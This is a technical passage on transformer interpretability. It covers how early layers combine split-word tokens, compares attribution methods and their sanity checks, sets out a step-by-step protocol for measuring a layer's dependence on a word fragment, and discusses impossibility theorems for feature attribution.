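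This makes it less likely that the last vector is simply a list of fragments. But a linear probe can fail even when all the information is still there, because the information has changed form. A vector that represents *Star Wars* implies both words in the title, though a probe trained on ordinary text may not be able to recover them. The layer can also still depend on an earlier token that has been erased. If replacing "Star" with "Trade" changes what the vector at "Wars" represents from a film to a type of economic conflict, the vector is highly sensitive to "Star" even though a probe can't identify that word.

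Feucht and colleagues used the effect to define a score for finding such units in text. A sequence scores higher the more the probes' confidence in its tokens drops between layers 1 and 9, and lower the more their confidence in the tokens just before it drops.

The method found about 1,800 sequences in Llama 2-7B when applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. Although erasure is clear on average, the method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were multi-token words or names, while some were longer phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words.

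### Two stages and the layers they take

The most direct evidence of how attention and the MLP work together comes from a patching study by Busigin and Pinter, who copied internal vectors between split words that shared one fragment. In Llama 2-7B, attention and the MLP both had their strongest effects in layer 1.

Busigin and Pinter measured success by how closely the vector at the last fragment resembled the vector of the unsplit word in layer 30. This similarity also predicts the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top guess for the next token matched its guess for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Copying the attention output from the matched word closed 53% of the gap in similarity, while copying it from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

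Most of the attention signal came from three of the layer's 32 heads. Copying the output of one of them closed 17% of the gap, and copying the other two together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, so testing the heads separately would have understated their combined effect. The signal travelled through the value vectors of the first fragment. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference, probably because the heads already attended to the first fragment in both runs.

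Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's next step as retrieving words from an internal lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter conclude that the MLP transforms its input continuously instead of looking up an entry. They multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. As the factor rose from 0 to 1, the similarity to the unsplit word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This result doesn't rule out a lookup, because scaling a retrieved vector would also change the stream smoothly. Gradually varying the attention signal that enters the MLP would be a better test, since a lookup should then produce a more abrupt change.

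Words with more fragments take more layers to combine. For pairs of words that differed only in their first fragment, Busigin and Pinter copied the whole stream at the last fragment and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. It was layer 2 for words with two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle fragments help carry information from the first fragment to the last. Disrupting what they had gathered from the first reduced the similarity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words.

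The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers the models took to join fragments depended on how they represent positions. Models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, joined fragments over 1 to 5 layers. Models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, took 5 to 10. BLOOM-7B1, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, was in between for words split into two fragments.

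| Position encoding | Models | Layer that closes 80% of the gap, two fragments | The same, four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| Distance penalty (BLOOM-7B1) | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned vectors | 5 | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets an early head pick out the previous position in a single step, whereas a model with learned vectors first has to compute which position that is. They haven't tested this explanation. The twelve models also differ in other ways, although size, depth, tokenizer and training data don't divide them into the same groups. The cleanest test would be to train otherwise identical models with different position encodings.

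The weight analysis found first-layer heads in the smallest GPT-2 that favour matching fragments. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, however, copying the stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Attention to the right fragment can evidently start several layers before the word is complete.

The layer at which detokenization happens also depends on the method, even for one word in one model. When Llama 2-7B reads a word split into two fragments, by layer 2 the residual stream at the second fragment already contains most of what later layers need, but it matches the whole word's embedding best in layer 15. Patching detects when the necessary information has arrived, while the embedding test detects when that information has taken a particular form.

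### Telling grouping from nearness

If an early layer has combined a word's tokens, its dependence profile should show a sharp drop in sensitivity between the word's first token and the token before it. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Once these are combined, the vector at "appiness" should be highly sensitive to "un" and "h" and much less sensitive to the previous word. If sensitivity depended only on distance, it would decline more smoothly. The fairest comparison keeps distance constant, as in the test for sentence boundaries in GPT-2, by comparing sensitivity to a token two positions back in the same word with sensitivity to a token two positions back in an earlier word.

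A word split into two fragments has only one fragment before the last, so its profile can't show a step within the word. The previous token would have a large share anyway, because early layers are generally sensitive to nearby tokens. Even a share well above the average for that distance could come from an attention head that copies the previous token without combining it with anything.

The neuron from the "Libertarian" example shows why the profile can't tell copying from combining. Compare it with a layer that only adds the two signals:

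| | Adding: s + e | Combining: max(0, s + e − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both fragments | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity to each fragment | 1 | 1 |
| Fall if one fragment is missing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall if both are missing | 2 | 0.5 |

Both cases give each fragment half of the total sensitivity, so their profiles are identical. Removing the fragments separately and then together distinguishes the cases. The separate effects add up to the joint effect in the first case, but to twice the joint effect in the second. In a real layer, attention and normalisation also make the effects of two tokens depend on each other, so the result needs a comparison with unrelated words at the same distance.

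Whether Llama 2-7B correctly combines adjacent fragments into a word can depend on how the word is split. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model treats the fragments much like the whole word and predicts continuations such as "technology". When the split is "advance" and "d", it instead predicts endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

To separate the effect of grouping from that of nearness, Busigin and Pinter repeated their attention experiment with ordinary pairs of words. They took 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". They then copied layer 1's attention output at the second word from one sequence to the other. "Cat" has no missing fragment to recover, so they measured how much closer this brought the final vector to the source sequence's final vector. Copying closed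 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The previous token is equally close in both conditions, so nearness can't explain the eightfold difference. But the conditions differ in more than whether the tokens form a word. Busigin and Pinter chose the split-word pairs so that the model reconstructed one word well and the other badly, and they describe no similar selection for the ordinary pairs. The choice between "the" and "a" may also matter less than most other word choices. A control with more varied first words, and with pairs selected for equally large differences, would give a better estimate of how much of the effect is specific to grouping.

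Familiar names are an intermediate case. "Jackson" is a complete word, unlike "arian", but "Peter Jackson" refers to a particular person whom neither word identifies alone. The evidence for names is correspondingly less complete:

| | Split word | Familiar name | Ordinary adjacent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Liber" + "tarian" | "Peter" + "Jackson" | "the" + "cat" |
| First-layer match in GPT-2 | Strong in some heads | Strong in some heads | Not specifically tested |
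| Probes lose the tokens' identity in early layers | Yes, at the last fragment | Yes, at the last token | Generally no |
| Gap closed by copying layer 1's attention output in Llama 2-7B | 50.8%, for artificial splits | Not tested | 6.2% |

Feucht and colleagues studied only names the model had learned, so their results can't show how much of the effect depends on that learning. One could test this by swapping first names among well-known people. The parts of each new name would be just as common individually and just as close together, but the full name wouldn't refer to anyone famous. If copying early attention outputs had a much larger effect for the real names, the likely reason would be that the model had learned them. Similar effects would suggest that early layers join any first name to the surname after it.

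Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments covered only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole, because the comparison required a single-token version of each word. Kaplan and colleagues recovered many naturally split words from their last fragments, but it is still unknown whether the same two stages produce them.

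## Choosing a method and checking its result

The methods give different answers about which token matters more even in the two-token example, where the earlier token is 3, the current token is 1 and the output y is 3.762.

| Measurement | Earlier token | Current token | Earlier token's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.091 | 1.329 | 45% | Response to nudges of equal size |
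| Gradient times input | 3.272 | 1.329 | 71% | Response to nudges of equal percentage |
| Decomposition with fixed attention | 2.642 | 1.119 | 70% | What each token's vector supplied |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.29 | 1.47 | 61% | Each token's part of the change from an all-zero input |
| Embedding set to zero | 2.031 | 2.262 | 47% | Loss when one token is zero and the other stays |
| Value set to zero | 2.642 | 0.119 | 96% | What the attention head collects from each position |

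All of these numbers are correct. The gradient norm is larger for the current token partly because that token's embedding is a third as long as the earlier token's, so a change of the same size is proportionally larger. Gradient times input compares the effects of equal percentage changes, which ranks the earlier token higher.

The decomposition and the zeroing test give different results mainly because they treat the query differently. When the current token's query increases the attention on an earlier token, the decomposition counts that increase as part of the earlier token's contribution. Setting the current token to zero removes this joint effect along with the current token's own contribution.

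Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up such joint effects differently. To compute Shapley values, we start with both tokens set to zero, add them in each order, and average each token's effect over the two orders. The earlier token contributes 1.5 if added first and 2.031 if added second, so its Shapley value is 1.766. The current token's is 1.997. Like the integrated gradients, these values sum to 3.762, but they give the current token 53% of the total rather than 39%.

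### Matching the method to the question

Gradient norms are the most practical choice for a first look at a long text, since each backward pass covers every token. They show which tokens a layer output is sensitive to, but not how the output would change if a word were replaced. Finding that out requires replacing the word and running the model again.

Decomposition is best for finding out what a vector is made of, for example whether a head that attends to a token adds anything from that token to the vector. Integrated gradients suit a comparison with a particular reference input, if the reference is a meaningful input for the model. Value zeroing isolates what one layer's attention passes on, while patching is better for finding the depth at which information arrives.

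When input tokens are redundant, removing one may have little effect, so researchers need to decide in advance whether they are measuring each token's contribution or the effect of removing it. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) borrow an example in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Taking away one shot changes nothing, yet both soldiers are responsible. They argue that an attribution should likewise credit every component that was active in the original run, but not a backup that becomes active only after something else is removed. That is a good rule for measuring contributions, but a researcher who wants to know what would happen without one token should accept the small effect as the answer.

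### Checking the calculation

The first check compares the gradient with small finite changes. For a step ε in a direction u,

[h(xᵢ + εu) − h(xᵢ − εu)] / 2ε ≈ Jᵢu.

In the example, changing the earlier token by 0.1 in each direction gives an estimated slope of 1.0905, close to the gradient of 1.0908. A clear mismatch at small steps usually means a programming error, such as reading the wrong layer, but the step can also be too small for the computer's arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 3.762 are about 0.016 apart. A step of 0.01 would change y by only 0.011, which the format can't represent accurately, so this check should use 32-bit arithmetic.

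Larger steps then show how far the gradient stays accurate. In the example, the gradient predicts the effect of lowering the earlier token to 2 fairly well but overstates the effect of lowering it to 0. This gap comes from the model's nonlinearity, not from an error.

In two other tests, the layer output at the studied position must stay the same. The first changes a token after that position in a model with a causal mask. The second randomises the weights of any layer above the one being studied. If the output changes by more than rounding error in either test, the code is measuring something else.

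The second check, for decompositions and integrated gradients, is to confirm that the contributions sum to the right total before taking any norms. A correct sum doesn't prove that the total is divided correctly among the tokens, as the Shapley values show.

### Untrained models and shuffled text

A profile may reflect the architecture or the input instead of anything the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing this by replacing a model's weights with random ones and repeating the attribution. They randomised the layers of image classifiers cumulatively from the top down, and also individually.

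Plain gradients changed substantially when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the absolute values still traced the outline of the object in the image. Both methods multiply by the input, so part of the input's pattern remains even when the gradient is meaningless. With text, the same multiplication could keep tokens with large-norm embeddings near the top of the ranking.

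Adebayo and colleagues also retrained models on randomly shuffled labels. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it on scrambled text, which takes a lot of compute. Giving scrambled text to an already trained model takes much less, but it tests whether the profile depends on the text's content rather than on training. For a study of split words, the most useful version shuffles the surrounding words and keeps each word's fragments together. An effect that comes from the word itself should remain after this shuffling.

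Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the weight test to four BERT-type models on four classification datasets. They compared the top quarter of tokens in a trained model with the top quarter in each of two other models. One was an equally accurate model trained from a different random start, and the other had an untrained classifier on top. The table shows the shared tokens as a percentage of all tokens in either list. Two random lists would score about 14%.

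| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

The gradient rankings hardly depended on whether the classifier had been trained. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classifier and kept the transformer's trained weights, so the rankings may reflect what the transformer had learned. A study of a layer's output has to randomise that layer and those below it, because the classifier does not affect that output.

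The type of random model matters too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's vectors into many rarely active features. Common quality scores for these features were often similar in trained and random versions of Pythia. Heap and colleagues used several random versions that would work equally well for measuring dependence on tokens:

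- the model's original weights from before training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

The third version is probably the best control for a dependence profile, because it changes what the layers learned without changing the embeddings or the typical size of the weights. Initial weights are often small, which makes attention nearly uniform, so a flat profile like that of the untrained GPT-2 could come partly from their size.

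Profiles should be compared by rank as well as by overall similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image model, one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top tenths was close to chance. Profiles of positive numbers often have high cosine similarities. For example, shares of 45% and 55% have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same shares reversed.

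Replacement tests can also depend on the model that chooses the replacements. In *Double Trouble* (2021), randomising a sentiment classifier reversed the sign of 71% of token scores when words were deleted, but only 62% when they were replaced with plausible alternatives. A second language model chose those alternatives, so its preferences may have influenced the scores both before and after the classifier was randomised.

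A sound method can still give a profile that barely changes after the weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the weights. In a transformer, the residual connection copies the current token's embedding forward whatever the weights are, so that token should keep a large share of the profile. Passing also doesn't prove that a method is good, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

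Sentences in which we know which word the model needs provide the opposite kind of control. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested BERT on sentences where one word, the cue, determines the correct form of a masked word. BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue, yet raw attention weights identified the cue less accurately than random scores did. This test is less conclusive for a single layer, because the model may use the cue in a different layer.

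### Varying the choices and the comparison

The next check is to repeat the measurement with different baselines. In the two-token example, setting each token to zero makes the current token look more important. But replacing the earlier token with 1 changes y by 1.762, while replacing the current token with 2 changes it by 1.119, so the earlier token now looks more important. Researchers should therefore try several replacement tokens, preferably at similar distances from the original in embedding space, and report whether the conclusion changes.

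Researchers should also check whether their result depends on normalisation, by comparing raw scores with shares, and gradient norms with and without multiplication by embedding length. It is also worth measuring the layer output before and after the next normalisation step, and with and without the residual term.

Comparisons should also control for position and token count. Each token's share of the total score shrinks as texts get longer, so texts being compared should have similar lengths. Tokens being compared should be the same distance from the studied position and outside the first few positions, where attention sinks are common. Adding up scores over a word's tokens also favours words that are split into more tokens.

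The mean and median can hide a small group of words with a strong dependence, so the whole distribution should be examined. For example, if the first fragment receives 5% of the sensitivity in 950 words and 60% in another 50, the median is 5% and the mean is 7.75%. A histogram or the 99th percentile would reveal those 50 words.

### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

Most faithfulness tests remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and record how much the model's output changes. Edin and colleagues use two such tests. Comprehensiveness is

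(1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)] / f(x),

where f is the model's output, N is the number of removals and x₋ᵢ is the text without the i highest-ranked tokens. A higher value is better. Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-ranked tokens first, so a lower value is better. To test a profile of a layer output h, we can replace the fraction in the formula with ‖h(x) − h(x₋ᵢ)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

In the two-token example, when tokens are removed by zeroing, rankings that put the current token first have a comprehensiveness of 0.80, and those that put the earlier token first have 0.77. The gradient norm therefore scores higher than integrated gradients and the decomposition. But this only shows that it better predicts the effect of zeroing tokens, not that it better describes what y is made of.

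Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that how inputs are removed can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 1 and 2 and inputs of 3 and 1, setting the inputs to zero one at a time lowers f by 3 and 2, exactly the scores from gradient times input. Adding 0.5 to each input instead changes f by 0.5 and 1, which matches the ranking by plain gradients.

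They found the same problem when they ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, where changing the replacement for removed pixels changed the ranking. Tests that start from an empty image and add pixels gave more stable rankings, but most of their score came from images unlike any the model normally receives. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed information well and kept the images realistic.

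*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated set of valid changes and a tolerance. An attribution has to predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance. Masking is a valid change if the model saw masked text during training. BERT's mask token meets this condition in BERT, but a zero vector generally doesn't in a language model.

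A test and an attribution method can define a missing token the same way, as in the GIM comparison. Edin and colleagues removed tokens by replacing them with a space, and also used the space as the reference when computing attributions. This treats the compared methods alike, but it doesn't show which would do best with another replacement.

Removal scores also need a comparison with an untrained model. Zafar and colleagues found that every method beat a random removal order even with an untrained classifier, so beating random removal is weak evidence that a method reflects what the model learned.

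### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared their Jacobian Scopes with integrated gradients and gradient times input on six models. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word is hard to guess without the full context, and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, which pairs German sentences with English translations. They set the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in each passage to zero and combined the resulting drops in the correct token's log-probability into one score.

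The table shows how much higher the best Scope scored than the best established method. The Scopes were significantly better in 10 of the 12 settings.

| Model | LAMBADA | IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.141 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.162 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.110 | −0.145 (significantly worse) |

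These gains are consistent but mostly small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, removing random tokens scored 0.26, the best established method scored 1.28 and the best Scope scored 1.32. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues compared the highest benchmark score among three Scopes with the highest among only two established methods.

The best-performing Scope was always Fisher or Temperature Scope. Semantic Scope, which is the ordinary gradient norm for the correct token's score, beat gradient times input in only half of the settings. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing a better direction in the output, not from leaving out the multiplication by the input.

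Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the embedding of a padding token in place of zeros. A Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings. In the one setting where integrated gradients had won, their score fell from 1.34 to 0.42, while Temperature Scope's fell from 0.99 to 0.48. Integrated gradients used a zero baseline, which matched the zeros in the original test and may have helped them win. This can't be the whole explanation, since they had no significant win in any other setting despite the same match. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and full attention may be responsible.

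The benchmark measures effects on the final prediction, so it can't be used to determine which method is best for an early layer. Determining that requires a removal test on the layer's output.

### A protocol for a split word

Suppose we want to know whether an early layer's output at the last fragment of a word depends on the first fragment. For example, if "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", we want to know whether the layer's output vector at "rolling" depends on "pat". The following protocol combines the methods and checks above.

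1. **Define the output.** Choose the layer and decide whether h is the whole residual stream or what the layer adds. In the first layer, replacing "pat" changes both by the same amount, because the residual term at "rolling" stays the same. In later layers the two can differ, so measure both.

2. **Collect words.** Take several hundred words that the tokenizer splits into two fragments, and place each in several natural sentences, away from the beginning of the text. Analyse longer words separately. Use a fifth of the words to settle the details of the method, and keep the rest for the final measurement.

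3. **Build a control.** Collect pairs of adjacent whole words, with one token each, that match the fragment pairs in token frequency and position. The previous token is then equally close in both groups.

4. **Replace the first fragment.** Insert about 20 other single tokens in place of "pat" and run the model each time. Include some that form another word, such as "st" for "strolling", and some that form none. Do the same with the first word of each control pair, matching the average distance between old and new embeddings. For each replacement, compute

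   D = ‖h − h′‖ / S,

   where h′ is the new output and S is the average distance between the outputs at the last tokens of two randomly chosen pairs from the same group. A D of 1 means that the replacement changes the output about as much as moving to an unrelated pair.

5. **Measure the noise.** Run some of the texts twice without changing them, and run others with a change after the last fragment. Any difference in h is numerical noise. If D is clearly above this level, the layer output depends on the first fragment. With full attention this will almost always be true, so the comparison with the control is more informative.

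6. **Add the gradient.** Estimate the Frobenius norm of the first fragment's Jacobian block, with and without multiplying by the embedding's length, and check it against small finite changes. If the gradient is small but D is large, the softmax may be saturated. If the gradient is large but D is small, the layer may be sensitive mainly to changes that real tokens don't produce.

7. **Test for redundancy.** Replace the first fragment together with other words that hint at it, such as "police" earlier in the sentence. If this changes h much more than the separate replacements would suggest, the layer may be able to get similar information from either source.

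8. **Repeat with controls.** Randomise the weights up to and including the studied layer, while keeping the trained embeddings and the size of the weights. Then return to the trained model and shuffle the surrounding words without separating the fragments. An effect specific to learned words should disappear in the first test and largely survive the second.

9. **Test for combination separately.** With two first fragments A₁ and A₂ and two last fragments B₁ and B₂, calculate

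   h(A₁B₁) − h(A₂B₁) − h(A₁B₂) + h(A₂B₂).

This is zero if the layer only adds a signal from each fragment. Attention and normalisation can make it nonzero for any two tokens, so its length should be compared with the result for the control pairs.

10. **Report every word.** Plot D for all the split words and all the controls, and give the raw distances too. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole words, because the sentences and replacements for one word are not independent. If D is higher for split words under every type of replacement, and the difference disappears with random weights, the layer has learned to depend on the first fragment more than on an ordinary previous word. If the two groups overlap almost completely, the layer may still depend on the fragment, but no more than nearness would explain.

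## What these measurements do not explain

Suppose a dependence profile has passed every check, and the fragment "pat" accounts for 40% of an early layer's sensitivity at "rolling". The layer's output there responds to "pat", but the profile does not show which properties of "pat" reached the output vector, how the layer computed them, or whether any later layer uses them.

### What the layer took from a token

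In BERT's last layer, the current token's median share of the sensitivity is only 10.7%, yet Brunner and colleagues identified that token 93% of the time by mapping the layer's vectors back to input embeddings. They tested the map on new sentences, choosing only among the tokens in the same sentence.

Picking a token from the same sentence is easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary, since an average sentence had only 58 candidates. The input embeddings also included a position vector, so the map may partly have identified where a token stood instead of which token it was. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the whole result, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. A stricter test would add the same position vector to every candidate.

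The last layer was more sensitive to another token than to the current one at 30% of positions, but the map failed to recover the current token at only 7%. So at least 23% of the time, the map recovered the current token even though the layer was more sensitive to a different one. Similar maps recovered neighbouring tokens much less often, and their success rate fell in deeper layers, even though the context as a whole accounts for more of the sensitivity there.

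A token can have a small share of a layer's sensitivity and still be identifiable from the layer's output. If the output is (0.1x₂, 0.9x₁), the current token x₂ has 10% of the sensitivity, but multiplying the first entry by 10 recovers it exactly. Conversely, a layer might respond strongly to whether a noun is singular or plural and to nothing else about it, so the noun could have 90% of the sensitivity even though thousands of other nouns would produce the same vector.

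The norm of a Jacobian block leaves out the directions in embedding space to which the layer responds. The full block's singular vectors give these directions, but finding out what they mean takes further experiments, such as replacing "cat" with "cats" and checking whether making other nouns plural has the same effect.

### Two mechanisms with the same profile

Let a and b be signals from two tokens, both equal to 1 in the text being studied. One layer adds them and subtracts a constant, and another multiplies them:

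| a | b | Adding: a + b − 1 | Multiplying: ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

At a = b = 1, the outputs are equal and both gradients are 1 in each layer, so the dependence profiles are identical. Replacing any single token in this text also fails to distinguish the mechanisms, because it leaves at least one signal at 1, and the difference between their outputs, ab − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1), is then zero.

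Changing both tokens together distinguishes a layer that adds their values, a and b, from one that multiplies them. A profile from a different text can also distinguish them. At a = 1 and b = 0, the adding layer is still equally sensitive to both tokens, while the multiplying layer is sensitive only to the second. Profiles from many texts therefore narrow down the possible mechanisms much more than one profile does.

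*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. It starts with all the functions a model might be computing, given its output for one input, and keeps those that would also produce the same explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If we know only that the function is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative. The gradient rules out functions with a different slope at that input, but the remaining functions can still take almost any values at other inputs.

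The gradient is informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds in a region around the input. In the example, changing both signals by 0.1 makes the outputs of the two mechanisms differ by only 0.01, so the gradient describes either one well over that range. Günther and colleagues write about models of tabular data, and a researcher with access to a transformer's weights knows far more about its layers than that they are differentiable. But the researcher cannot get that additional knowledge from the profile.

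### Whether later layers use the information

A dependence profile covers only the layer's output, so a token can have a large share even if later layers ignore what the vector contains about it. Probes don't show whether later layers use that information either. A probe's accuracy shows that a classifier can read a property from a vector, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) therefore recommends using probes to find where information is, then running causal tests. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, in which the researcher edits the vector to change a property and checks whether the next-token prediction changes.

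*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading with editing in six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training, on four kinds of task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 at every size after 1,000 training steps. Xun then added each probe's direction to the residual stream. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, adding it affected the model's answer no more clearly than adding random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, it made the answer worse.

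Xun's paper is a single-author preprint, and its result doesn't rule out that the models used the information. The best direction for reading a property may differ from the direction that later layers use. The models may also spread the information over several layers or positions, and Xun edited only one site at a time.

Activation patching replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't require a guess about the direction. For example, an experiment can copy the vector at "rolling" from a text with "strolling" into a text with "patrolling". If this moves the later predictions towards "strolling", the later layers use something in that vector. Patching doesn't identify which part of the vector they use, and testing many connections between components takes many runs.

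In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) try to avoid those runs by tracing credit backwards from the prediction through queries, keys and values, using one forward pass. They tested this on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Alice". The correct name received the most credit in 97% of the prompts. Unlike a dependence profile, this method separates the routes by which a name affects the prediction. But the credit each route receives depends on the method's rules for dividing it, so confirming a route still requires an intervention.

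### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove limits on what some attribution methods can reveal about a model's behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls as one input feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

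Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorems also require that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline sometimes falls outside the range of interest, as an all-zero baseline usually does. Finally, the set of possible models must include any local behaviour under consideration, extended outside that range by straight-line pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

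Under these assumptions, some model in the set combines any chosen local behaviour with any chosen score. A small example shows why. Let the feature be 3, the baseline 0 and the range of interest 2.5 to 3.5. The following points, joined by straight lines, define two models:

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Near a feature value of 3, model A's output increases with the feature and model B's decreases. Both outputs are 1 higher at 3 than at the baseline, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 for both models. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't change this score, because linearity requires it to be the same as for this feature alone.

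Therefore, no test based only on the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a test recognises every rising model with probability at least p, the success rate it can guarantee for falling models is at most 1 − p. The same limit applies to distinguishing models that respond to the feature from models that don't.

The gradient does better here. It is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for such questions if the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients can fail even then, because the model's behaviour near a distant baseline affects their scores.

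The theorem describes the worst case, so it leaves open how well integrated gradients work on typical models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, none of them transformers, on each of eight standard datasets and varied individual features. In almost all the tests, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at whether a feature raised the output or affected it at all. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

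### From predictions to layer outputs

Bilodeau and colleagues write about predictions, but their argument doesn't require the output to be a prediction. It should also apply to the projection of a layer output on a direction, vᵀh, if the network up to that layer is flexible enough. That is plausible after several attention and MLP sublayers, but the second assumption may fail at the first attention sublayer, because its heads can only produce weighted averages of value vectors.

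The theorems also don't cover most of the other measurements. They apply only to methods that are complete and that depend on nothing but the function the network computes. Gradient norms are not complete. Decompositions such as the detached Jacobian add up to the output, but they depend on the network's internal values. The two-mechanism example still applies to gradient norms, though.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, involving only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features rather than individual features. Groups also help in the two-mechanism example. Removing either signal alone can't distinguish the adding layer from the multiplying layer, but setting both signals to zero lowers the adding layer's output by 2 and the multiplying layer's by 1.

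### Asking a narrower question

In response to the theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that settle it. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, testing enough randomly chosen inputs will detect any change above a given size with probability as close to 1 as desired. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach can't cover every possible change to an embedding with 768 entries.

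The problem is easier for text because only a finite number of embeddings can occur. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so running it once with each of them in a given position fully determines how a layer's output depends on that position when the rest of the text stays fixed. Most questions need far fewer runs. For example, two runs show how much the vector at "rolling" changes when "st" replaces "pat".

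Even with all 50,257 runs, the result is certain for only one text. The runs also would not distinguish the adding layer from the multiplying one, because telling them apart requires changing two tokens together.

### Tracing attention through features

A dependence profile can show that a vector responds to an earlier token without showing why a head attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting the vectors at the two positions into features with a sparse autoencoder. Before the softmax, an attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

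s = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼ uᵢᵀMuⱼ + remaining terms.

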